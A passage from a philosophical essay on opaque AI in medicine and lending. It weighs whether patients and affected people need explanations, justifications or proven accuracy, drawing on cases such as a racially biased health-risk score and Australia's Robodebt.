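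They also consider patients who would feel alienated on learning that a recommendation had a bad basis. They reply that a Kantian and a utilitarian can each find the other's reasons for abolishing slavery irrelevant without supporting abolition any less. Likewise, they argue, a patient with good reasons for palliative care should not care that a machine recommended it because of badminton, and a doctor who doesn't mention the badminton is not paternalistic. The analogy assumes that the good reasons are sufficient on their own. People do not condemn slavery because a reliable machine told them to, but a patient may accept the recommendation partly because of the program's record. If the program's choice rested on an accident of the training data, its record supports the recommendation less in her case, and she has lost some of the relevant support for her decision.

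### A second model that argues for the recommendation

Muralidharan and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a hypothetical system called Justifiable AI. A black box makes the recommendation, and a second model, which could be a language model, produces one or more arguments for it from the patient's history, the known effects of the treatment and a rough outline of her values. Each argument must make explicit which values would justify the recommendation. It doesn't have to match the black box's calculation, so it is an attempt to state normative reasons, not motivating ones.

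The model for this is a system that labels birds. One network classifies the bird in a photograph as a western grebe. Another compares the photograph with what is known about the species and generates a justification that mentions the bird's long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eyes. According to *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, an earlier article by the same three authors, the justification is detailed enough to show why the bird is not a similar species such as the Laysan albatross. The first network may have used quite different features, but anyone who can see the photograph can check the ones in the justification.

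Applied to Alice, the system would work like this:

1. The black box recommends palliative care without knowing about the birth.
2. The second model argues that chemotherapy would extend her life by only 6 months, at the cost of a moderate loss of quality.
3. Bob checks the argument against her file and current medical knowledge.
4. Alice replies that 6 months is exactly what she wants and that she will put up with moderate discomfort.
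5. They reject the recommendation and choose chemotherapy.

The second model helps Alice because she can see that its reason does not apply to her. For Hal, the same procedure supports the recommendation. The argument is that chemotherapy causes tiredness, nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite, and that few people would accept these for six extra months. Hal loves food and agrees, so the badminton no longer matters to him.

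This division of labour is sensible in principle. The second model proposes an argument, the doctor checks its facts and the patient checks its values. They don't need a complete questionnaire, because only the values relevant to the argument have to come up. But the model will also write an argument for a wrong recommendation. Muralidharan and colleagues rely on the doctor and patient to notice the error, although people can find a false rationale convincing.

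Susan's notes could show that Dave belongs to a culture that values food, but the second model could not determine from them how much he personally cares about it. Many people with the same background would choose the extra years. At most, the model should prompt Susan to ask him, which would still be useful because nobody else in the story thought of the question.

### A health score that predicted cost instead of need

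A real case of a misleading proxy comes from American hospitals, which use commercial software to select patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of them in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software marked patients above the 97th percentile for automatic enrolment and prompted doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

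Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether patients with the same score were, on average, in the same condition:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Here R is the risk score, Y is an outcome, and E is the average of Y among patients of a given group with a given score. The software did well when Y was the cost of a patient's care but badly when Y was illness. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

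This happened because the software predicted cost. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. In the hospital's data, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions on average, but their care cost only 12% more. A sick patient who had received little care therefore looked healthy.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to measure the effect on enrolment. They swapped a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those marked for automatic enrolment rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias on national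 data covering more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

The paper that introduced Dave cites this study in support of the third premise. It argues that scrutiny of the software could reveal how it calculated expected spending, but not whether it selected the right patients. To judge that, one must first decide whether the extra help should go to those who need it most or to those who would benefit most. The paper is right that examining the software can't settle this question. The hospitals had already taken a position, since they assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

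They also suggest that spending could be a fair proxy if expected benefit were the right criterion, because Black patients use less care even when insured. This is doubtful, since patients who have used little care because they had trouble getting it may benefit more than others from a programme that gives them better access.

The study also counts against the argument in one respect. The researchers found the disparity by comparing scores with health records, which an outsider with the right data could have done without knowing anything about the software. But they could explain it only because they knew what the software had been built to predict, and this knowledge led directly to the repair. They stress that researchers without such access can usually only guess at the mechanism.

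A critic of transparency could answer that a model's target is a fact about its design rather than its inner workings, and that a company could disclose the target of even the most opaque network. The distinction is fair, and Muralidharan and colleagues already assume that Bob knows his program's target. But it narrows their conclusion, because many people who ask for transparency also want to know the target, and in this case the target was the right information.

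This knowledge would have helped an auditor more than a patient. A Black patient whom the software passed over could have received a reasonable-sounding argument that her predicted needs were moderate, but she would have had no way to see that sicker Black patients were missing out as a group.

### Whether the doctor can supply the fit without the machine

Susan could have asked Dave what he wanted from his remaining time. If doctors can find out how a treatment fits a patient's life by talking to the patient, it isn't obvious that the AI system has to help. This objection is compatible with the first two premises but challenges the further assumption that a decision-support system should supply the justification.

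Bjerring and Busch accept part of this argument, although they also start from shared decision-making. They assume that some future black boxes will outperform doctors in accuracy and knowledge, and argue that doctors would then be obliged to follow them, as a general practitioner follows a specialist. Other considerations can override this obligation, so if the recommended treatment conflicts with the patient's central values, she and her doctor can look for another. They therefore see no obvious conflict between black boxes and the ideal of treating patients as people with values of their own.

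Bjerring and Busch do see a conflict with a second ideal, that doctor and patient should decide as partners who share the relevant information. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, retells their example. An opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the side effects to expect. Her doctor can't tell her why this treatment is more likely to have good results than the alternatives. Bjerring and Busch, and Holm after them, conclude that shared decision-making calls for an explanation of the output. Muralidharan and colleagues think this demand is misdirected.

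If such an explanation shows that the system relied on an inherited mutation, the woman's doctor can tell her how much this mutation raises the risk of cancer in the other breast, and she can weigh that risk against the operation. But she learns nothing about her cancer if it shows that the system relied on her postcode. In both cases she needs the medical reason for expecting the operation to work better, and an explanation of the system provides it only if the system happened to use it. To this extent the example favours Muralidharan and colleagues. But it also shows that reasons tied to her values are not enough, because Muralidharan and colleagues leave the medical evidence mainly to the doctor, and this doctor doesn't have it.

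Holm's other example, a patient called Hannah, concerns values alone. One treatment would stop Hannah from pursuing an activity that is very important to her, or perhaps her religion forbids the treatment. Deciding what to do requires premises about her values as well as statistics, so no output, however accurate, can settle which treatment she should have. This is a good argument against treating a prediction as a decision, but it does not support Holm's demand for explanations, because a full account of how the system reached its output would still lack the premises about Hannah's values.

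AI systems could predict medical facts and leave the recommendation to people. In the chemotherapy example, a tool that reported only "10 months without treatment, 16 with it" and the likely side effects would serve both patients better than one that recommended palliative care. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, suggests something similar for a patient whose scan a system has rated 87% likely to show cancer. Her list of useful information requires no description of the algorithm. It covers what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform poorly, and what the alternatives are.

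Muralidharan and colleagues give two replies to the proposal. The first is that tools such as Watson already make value-laden recommendations and that developers are unlikely to stop. This may be true, but it doesn't show that such tools are a good idea. The second is that someone should also be able to understand why a medical prediction is right. That seems correct, but that person could be the doctor or a specialist rather than the patient.

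The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that patients must get their reasons from a machine. Its weak point is that the doctor has to know which questions to ask and what each option would lead to. Bob has a recommendation but no forecast, and Susan doesn't notice that there is anything to ask.

### Whether a good record is reason enough

Another objection targets the second premise. If a system is nearly always right, a patient may have enough reason to follow it, whether or not she can see how its recommendation fits her values. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, argue that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit wants to know how well a system's reading of the data matches the facts, and she could not do her job if she always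 stopped to trace causes. Understanding the causes matters mainly for future patients, because it helps researchers build better systems.

Accuracy is always measured against some standard. A system that uses average ratings for life on chemotherapy could pick the treatment with the most QALYs in 99% of cases and still give the wrong advice to the patient who rates those months at 0.7. Pierce and colleagues don't deny this, and want support systems to be compatible with the value-based choices that come afterwards. Their argument works best when nearly everyone wants the same outcome, such as surviving an infection.

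They also concede that accuracy across a whole group cannot reveal a mistake about one patient. Dave's inventors build on this point. Even a system that is right 99% of the time is wrong in 1% of cases, and a good argument against its output may show that this is one of them. Philosophers call such a consideration a defeater. Its force depends on how often it turns up when the system is wrong and how often when it is right. Suppose a particular kind of objection applies in 50% of the wrong cases and in 0.1% of the right ones. Among 100,000 cases:

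| | Cases | Cases with the objection |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 99,000 | 99 |
| System wrong | 1,000 | 500 |

The system is right in 99 of the 599 cases where the objection applies, or about 16.5%. A doctor who finds such an objection should not follow the system, despite its record.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often the objection applies when the system is right. If that rate were 5%, the objection would apply in 4,950 of the right cases, and the system would still be right in about 91% of all cases where the objection applies. For the objection to make an error more likely than not, the rate must be below about 0.5%. A documented allergy to the recommended drug might meet that standard, but a doctor's feeling that the recommendation is odd almost certainly doesn't.

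*Three Observations about Justifying AI* proposes a test that runs into this problem. Under the test, if the second model can produce only a nonsensical medical argument for a recommendation, the doctor should treat that as good evidence that the black box has made a mistake. But the article also points out gaps in medical knowledge, such as the poor understanding of why lithium stabilises mood. A correct recommendation can therefore lack a plausible argument, and this may happen often in poorly understood areas of medicine. The test is more useful when the argument contains a definite error, such as a claim that contradicts the patient's file.

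The article also considers letting the patient choose between the treatment her doctor can justify and the one the more reliable system recommends. It argues that this is of limited help, because some patients arrive unconscious and it isn't up to patients which of them is treated first. Patients may also be poor judges of how far to trust a new technology.

### Values that take shape in the conversation

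The second premise assumes the patient already has values that the recommendation can fit. Many people have never had to decide how much discomfort six months of life is worth, and they work it out while talking to their doctor. Holm quotes a definition of shared decision-making in which clinicians support patients "to achieve informed preferences", which implies patients may not have such preferences at the start. Alice may want more time only as long as she expects the side effects to be moderate.

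This is a serious problem for a system that relies on a list of preferences, since the list may record answers that the patient would give up after ten minutes of discussion. Justifiable AI handles the problem better because an argument such as "palliative care is better if comfort matters more to you than six extra months" does not require Alice to have ranked comfort and time beforehand. She can discover what she thinks by considering the condition.

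The same flexibility creates a risk, because an argument can shape the values it is supposed to fit. When Hal reads that few people would accept the side effects for six more months, he may take other people's preferences as a hint about what is reasonable. In the proposed design, the second model generates arguments only for the treatment that the black box has recommended. Alice already knew what she wanted, so she could weigh the argument against that. A patient who was still undecided would hear a case for palliative care but none for chemotherapy, unless her doctor made one, and she might come to prefer the recommended treatment only because she had heard one side.

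## Whether proven accuracy is enough

Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work. They used aspirin against pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers are still working out how it relieves pain. That trust rests on clinical trials and on the agencies and doctors who vouch for the drug. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge AI in the same way. On this view, Bob needs good evidence that the program works, but he doesn't have to tell Alice how it reached its recommendation or find her an argument for it.

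### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

People have long expected experts to explain their advice. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge needs a particular beam because engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to calculate them. According to *"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022), London argues that medicine often lacks this kind of causal knowledge, so tested results are a better guide than explanations.

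Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much of the breast as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got cancer and died more often than those who did not.

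London therefore called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", unless patients gain something that makes up for the lost accuracy. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. The black box's extra accuracy doesn't help patients if clinicians don't use it.

London wanted hospitals to use each program only for tasks on which tests had shown it to be accurate, just as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He did not think a good score alone was reason to trust a program, and he wanted trials to compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients and checks to continue after hospitals started using it.

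London applied this to the model that linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia. The model was right about who was likely to die under usual care, but nobody had tested it on who could safely go without intensive treatment, and it would have been wrong about that. He added that a readable model can make such mistakes more likely, because people take its associations for causes. But someone still has to notice that the question has changed, and a doctor who can read a rule about asthma is more likely to do so.

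The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug is the same substance in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can depend on local equipment, as the Mount Sinai case showed. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, note that Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. People also agree on what a painkiller is for, whereas someone would have to decide what counts as the right treatment before a trial could show that Bob's program works.

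Babic and colleagues add that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust in it. They imagine a simple, fully transparent program for the organ queue that weighs all the right factors, but reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this program would trust it less. Accuracy tests can also miss a rule like this. If one patient in 500 drives such a car, the rule would hardly change the program's overall results, but anyone who read the program's rules would find it immediately.

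### Reliability as a ground for belief

Durán and Jongsma support London's position with reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Jongsma apply a version called computational reliabilism to dose-AI, an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because a reliable program calculated it.

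The formal definition compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable system) > P(next results are trustworthy, given an unreliable system that has been lucky so far).

This separates a reliable system from one with a lucky record, but it does not say how reliable a system must be. A program that is right 60% of the time would pass if the alternative were a coin toss. The theory therefore depends on the evidence for reliability, and Durán and Jongsma adopt four kinds from earlier work on computer simulations:

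- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** they check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only an incidental assumption.
- **Past use:** they look at where similar systems have succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the system and its results.

Experts can reject a program that does well in tests. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of software that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if the software did well on a technical test, it would not count as reliable on this theory, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality. But to make that judgment, the experts must know what the software uses as input, which is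 already a modest form of transparency.

Durán and Jongsma object that explanation methods move the problem elsewhere. A heat map may convince a doctor that she understands the black box, but the method that produced the map is opaque to her too, and she needs a reason to trust it. The objection works against LIME and similar methods, but not against readable models. Durán and Jongsma end by adding transparency to their list of evidence and calling it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

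### When the doctor and the tool disagree

In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan examined three problems that interpretability is supposed to solve, and argued that people can solve each without it. According to Buijsman, her answer to the problem of justification is also reliabilist, meaning that users are justified in relying on a system if it is reliable enough.

The next problem is discrimination. Krishnan replies that auditors can find it by comparing outcomes across groups, and that developers can correct it without making the model interpretable. The study of the American health score supports her, because researchers found the racial disparity without tracing the software's calculations. But an audit covers only the groups that someone thinks to compare, and few auditors would think to check outcomes for sports-car drivers.

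The remaining problem is how to reconcile a person's judgment with a machine's output when they differ. Krishnan suggests it is enough to know which features the system used. This can help, since a doctor who knows the tool never received the patient's allergy record has a good reason to overrule it.

Accuracy figures alone are also somewhat useful. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of cases, a tool does so in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, both are right in 72, only the tool is right in 18, only the doctor is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2. The accuracy of the final decision depends on what the doctor does in the 26 cases where they disagree.

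| When they disagree, the doctor | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|
| Keeps her own answer | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 85% |
| Always follows the tool | 90% |
| Can always tell which of them is right | 98% |

If she knows only the two accuracy figures, she should always follow the tool, and her own judgment adds nothing. To do better than 90%, she needs help recognising the 8 cases in which she is right and the tool is wrong. An explanation might provide that help, and so might a good argument against the tool's answer or a warning about the kinds of case it handles badly.

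### Accurate tools and good outcomes

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that outcomes are what matter. He compares the accuracy camp's position to what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, under which a procedure such as a criminal trial is just if it leads to the right result often enough. But the procedure here is a person using a tool, so the result also depends on how the person uses it. In several experiments Buijsman reviews, an accurate tool did not lead to better decisions because people ignored good advice or stopped thinking for themselves. A hospital that tested only the tool in the table above would report 90% accuracy, but the decisions its staff made with the tool might be right only 85% of the time.

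In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote also judges opacity by its effects, arguing that it matters to the extent that it may prevent a model from working in new settings or prevent clinicians from making good decisions with machines.

Buijsman's other argument concerns mistakes that people discover later. A person who knows which data went into a decision can correct a wrong entry, but to object to the reasoning, they need to know what it was. Developers also need to know why a system failed to stop it from failing again. Sometimes they can guess, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway, but many errors are subtler. Buijsman admits that even a correct diagnosis may not lead to a repair, because developers can do little with a neural network except retrain it. Researchers have begun to change specific parts of a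 network directly, but the effects are not always what they intended.

This is a strong argument against measuring a tool in isolation, but a weaker one for explanations. Buijsman reports that counterfactuals and lists of important features have so far improved people's decisions little or not at all. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, an argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. London had already asked for trials that measure what happens to patients. If doctors in such a trial used the tool as they would in practice, the trial would show whether they ignored the tool or followed it blindly. But the trial would not give a patient any way to correct a mistake in her own case.

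### Explanations for decisions, not deciders

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that some decisions need explanations, but thinks it is a mistake to require them just because a system uses AI. If his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain why, but if she starts dancing, he would accept a shrug. The need for an explanation comes from the action and the harm it can cause, so it would be odd to demand that all children, or all AI systems, be explicable.

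Many uses of AI therefore need only good performance. When software flags a mole as malignant, the patient gets a biopsy, and dermatologists themselves struggle to describe what a malignant mole looks like. Another program analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected 93% of cardiac arrests, against 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins argues that it can't cause harm, since a case it misses would have been missed without it. But he acknowledges the worry that operators may come to assume there is no arrest when the program doesn't flag one, and so miss an arrest they would otherwise have recognised.

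For decisions that do need explanations, such as refusing a loan, Robbins would not accept a good record instead. He imagines that the world's best heart surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. Nobody would accept that this was right because the best surgeon did it. He concludes that machine learning should not make such decisions at all, even with an explanation attached, because of what he calls a catch:

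1. An explanation is useful for checking a decision only if someone knows which considerations are acceptable.
2. If people already know the acceptable considerations, they can write them into an ordinary program.
3. Machine learning is then unnecessary.

A lender who knows that debt and income are relevant and height is not could simply program those rules. If an explanation reveals a link nobody had thought of, such as one between eye colour and a disease, researchers can test it and then add it to the rules.

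Babic and colleagues reject the second step. A law school might agree that only college grades and admission test scores should count, without knowing how to combine them to find the most talented students. Machine learning can estimate how much weight each should get. This is a good reply, but a model with two inputs could be a simple weighted sum, so the example supports machine learning more than it supports black boxes. The second step also fails where people can recognise a consideration but cannot program it. A dermatologist may know that an irregular border is a warning sign in a mole without being able to write a rule that finds one in a photograph. A reviewer can also reject a loan decision that was based on the applicant's height without having a complete list of what should count.

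### Whether people meet the standard themselves

People who demand explanations may also be holding machines to a higher standard than they hold humans. John Zerilli, whose defence of explainable AI appeared earlier, made this charge with several co-authors in 2019. Durán and Jongsma use it to argue that doctors can be responsible for decisions they make with opaque tools, just as they are when they use an MRI scanner they can't fully explain.

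Zerilli and his co-authors point out that people usually justify even important decisions in a few sentences. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes in the first few seconds, then sincerely give other reasons for the decision. Yet in 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in some safety-critical fields, even if that made it less accurate. Zerilli and his co-authors fear that such rules would keep the best tools out of the fields that need them most.

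They do not conclude that accuracy is enough. They support a right to an explanation and think it should resemble the reasons people give each other, so they side with Muralidharan and colleagues against explanations of a model's inner workings. Their charge also does little to weaken the demand that a treatment fit the patient's values, because that demand applies to human doctors too. The doctor who told his patient to trust him after thirty years still owed her reasons, even though he was right about the treatment.

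Treating people and programs equally need not mean setting identical requirements for them. Peters identifies one relevant difference, that people tend to stick to the reasons they have given. London notes an advantage of machines, that a program is much easier to test and improve than an expert's judgment. Hospitals can therefore reasonably ask for more test results from a program than from a doctor.

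### Being entitled to believe and being entitled to act

Much of this dispute is about what "justified" means. A doctor may be justified in believing an output, or in acting on it when treating a particular person, and neither guarantees the other. Durán and Jongsma draw this distinction themselves, and consider a justified belief in the output necessary but not sufficient for acting on it.

They illustrate it with software that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a blood infection. Two groups of doctors trust the same warning and both put safety first. One group gives antibiotics at once because the infection can kill, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. More evidence that the software is reliable would not settle which group is right.

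It is also possible to be entitled to act without being entitled to believe. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 moles, of which 20 are malignant. It is right about 95% of the malignant moles and 95% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 19 | 1 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 |

Only 19 of the 68 flagged moles (about 28%) are malignant. A doctor should not believe that a flagged mole is malignant, but she should still order a biopsy, because that level of risk justifies a small operation, though not chemotherapy.

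Once the two senses are separated, the drug comparison and computational reliabilism hold up well as arguments about belief. A doctor doesn't need to know how a well-tested program works to believe its forecast. Robbins's point that the need for an explanation depends on the decision still holds for action. London's argument also supports action when people agree on the aim and the alternatives are clearly worse, as with an accurate test for an infection that everyone wants to cure, but it can't settle which aim to choose.

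Holm contrasts two views of when a clinician is justified in using a black box's output. On the Validation View, she is justified if the system has passed the tests that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, she also needs a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced the output. Holm rejects the Validation View for decisions that doctor and patient share, though he allows that a doctor may sometimes defer to a system on accuracy alone. He points out that evidence-based medicine itself asks doctors to combine the best research with their own expertise and the patient's values.

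This shows that validation is not enough for shared decisions, but it doesn't show that the Explanation View is true. Both views could be false, because the missing element may be something other than an account of the system. In Hannah's case it was a premise about what she values, and for a patient whose doctor doesn't know why one operation should work better than another, it is medical evidence.

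Rueda and colleagues see a different limit to accuracy when patients compete for livers. They accept that accuracy is central to getting the most benefit from scarce organs, but argue that a fair procedure must also be accountable, unbiased and open. Even if a doctor is justified in believing that one patient would live longer with the liver than another, the patient who loses can still ask, as Tom could in the kidney queue, whether the ranking was based on the right factors.

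The distinction also explains why the system's role matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. An autonomous system acts directly on its output, so nobody considers whether the output is a good enough reason to treat this patient.

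### What a success rate tells one patient

A tool's accuracy across a population is evidence about an individual, even though it was measured on other people. If the tool was right about 95% of the people in a trial, and a patient knows of nothing that sets her apart from them, then 95% is the best estimate of the chance that it is right about her.

But she usually knows more, including the tool's output. The mole tool is right in 95% of all cases, in 28% of those it flags and in more than 99.8% of those it clears. A patient with a flagged mole who hears only the 95% figure will be far more frightened than she should be.

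She also belongs to narrower groups. Robbins describes a skin-cancer program that outperformed dermatologists but did poorly on dark skin. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 moles belong to patients with dark skin, and the program is right about 70 of them. If it is right about 880 of the other 900, its overall accuracy is still 95%, but its accuracy for patients with dark skin is 70%. An explanation of her result might not reveal this, since the program does not count skin colour for or against a diagnosis. Testing each group separately would reveal it, which is a point in favour of the accuracy camp.

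Such testing has a limit, because the more closely a group resembles one patient, the fewer past cases it contains. Someone has to judge which of her characteristics should define the group, and that takes medical knowledge as well as statistics. Some of the characteristics that matter may not be in the data. A trial of the program that advised Dave could show how often it was right for men of his age with his cancer, but it could show this for patients who value shared meals above all only if someone had asked patients what they valued.

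## Whether people have a right to an explanation

A patient who distrusts a program's recommendation can refuse the treatment, but a borrower usually can't opt out of the system that scores her credit. She didn't choose that system, and the next bank may use the same one. Some philosophers argue that people in her position have a right to an explanation. Laws in Europe and the United States already require lenders to tell her something, but what they require differs from what the philosophers propose.

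### Explanations that let people look after their own interests

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge. He never learns the rules of the court, so he cannot obey them or show that he is innocent. Vredenburgh compares his situation to that of teachers in Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model to evaluate them and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

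What Josef K. and the teachers lacked is what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. It consists of three abilities: to influence the rules by making one's interests and values known, to plan ahead so as to meet the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The argument for the right runs:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever they cannot avoid an institution that has power over them.
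2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore, people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

Vredenburgh defends the third premise with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. The employers used personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh argues that people still need explanations, because most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father who can act on a piece of evidence like this. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably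 won't know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. To challenge the decision, she needs to know the employer's reason for using the score.

The right therefore covers two kinds of explanation. A rule-based normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for having it, or for applying it to this case. It helps people influence rules and challenge decisions. A rule-based causal explanation combines the rule with general evidence about what people can do to meet it, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. It helps people plan. Vredenburgh distinguishes this from a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed one output of the model rather than what causes repayment in the population.

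This version of the right largely escapes the objection that transparency gives people the wrong information. It is a right to normative reasons, and Vredenburgh thinks people can usually do without the motivating reasons behind their own case. Robodebt, an Australian system for recovering welfare payments, shows why. It averaged people's yearly income over 26 fortnights, as if they had earned it evenly. A seasonal worker might earn 26,000 dollars in half a year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. The system would count 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and calculate that she owed money. Once she knows the general rule, she can see the mistake and prove it with her payslips.

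Discrimination is harder to detect in a single case. Vredenburgh points out that American law relies on statistical patterns, such as an employer hiring one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group, and that the employer must then justify its practice. This protects groups better than it protects April, the applicant Herbert's software left out of its top three. She could have a valid complaint about her own rejection even if the company's overall figures looked fine.

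Cost is the most difficult part of the argument. Short explanations may be too crude to use, and explanations tailored to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should describe their rules in general terms and that people should have free experts to help them. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. An expert who sees many such cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

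For a neural network, Vredenburgh suggests getting the general rules from a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin's objection applies here, since the simpler model can match the network's outputs and still misdescribe how the network reached them. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems allow only a rough description. If such a system imposes serious harms or decides on things people are entitled to, and the people affected have no chance to learn how to meet its rules, the right forbids its use. So the right would rule out black boxes in some fields, however accurate they are. Rougher descriptions may be acceptable when an institution distributes benefits.

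### Explanations for the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person affected. Lazar starts from power, the ability to shape other people's prospects when they cannot do the same to you. AI systems let fewer people exercise more of it. For example, the company behind COMPAS can affect court decisions across many American jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

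Good results alone don't make such power acceptable. Its holders must also follow proper procedures in using it, which Lazar calls legitimacy, and have the right to use it, which he calls authority. Both depend on publicity, meaning that the people who authorise the power can find out whether its holders meet these conditions. Lazar imagines a town that appoints a thousand litter constables by a secret computer lottery and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter but can't show that he is a constable. In Lazar's view, the town tried to give him authority and failed.

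Publicity doesn't require an explanation of every decision. An institution must be able to explain its system when the public asks, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. Lazar's list of what it must explain includes a good deal about the workings of the system:

- which rules the system applies, and which data its makers trained it on
- whether it treats relevantly similar people alike
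- whether a tiny change in the input, or an arbitrary choice between equally accurate models, would have reversed the result
- which people made the choices that led to the result, and who authorised them

This is a better argument for algorithmic transparency than any about a single patient's treatment. Lazar also discusses Robodebt, which he criticizes for applying a rule it should not have applied. A welfare recipient who did owe the money might have had no complaint about her own notice, but the public would still have had one about the system. Nobody could have discovered the problem with the system from a good justification of her debt.

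Lazar's argument gives less support to a refused borrower's claim to an explanation. A lender could publish a report on its system that satisfies the public and still leave her with no idea why it turned her down. The argument also applies more clearly to a government, or to a credit agency whose scores most banks use, than to one small lender among many.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) argue that decision-makers owe individuals due consideration, and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. Part of the duty concerns evidence, and the paper discusses accuracy, the neglect of available evidence and the use of morally inadmissible evidence. Another part is practical and covers the rule a decision-maker uses to turn a prediction into a decision.

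Suppose an applicant missed three loan payments while she was in hospital and sends the bank a letter from her doctor. If the bank's model cannot take the letter as input and nobody reads it, the bank has ignored evidence about her, even if the model is accurate for applicants in general. Even a perfect explanation afterwards would only let her find out that the bank had not considered the letter. On this account, explanations are valuable largely as a way to check whether a decision-maker has met its other duties to the applicant.

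### Objections to the right

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations can protect people's autonomy and help them detect unfairness and social harm, but doubts that this adds up to a right. In her example, a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The applicant can use this information to improve her chances next time. To judge whether the refusal was fair, she also needs to know why loan history counts. It may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may simply go together with being well off. At this point she is asking for reasons, and Taylor sees three difficulties:

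1. With a complex system, nobody may be able to say reliably which factors made the difference.
2. An automated system may have no reasons to report. Taylor compares the request to asking a cloud why it rained.
3. The right would subject companies to far more scrutiny than people ever applied to bank managers or actuaries.

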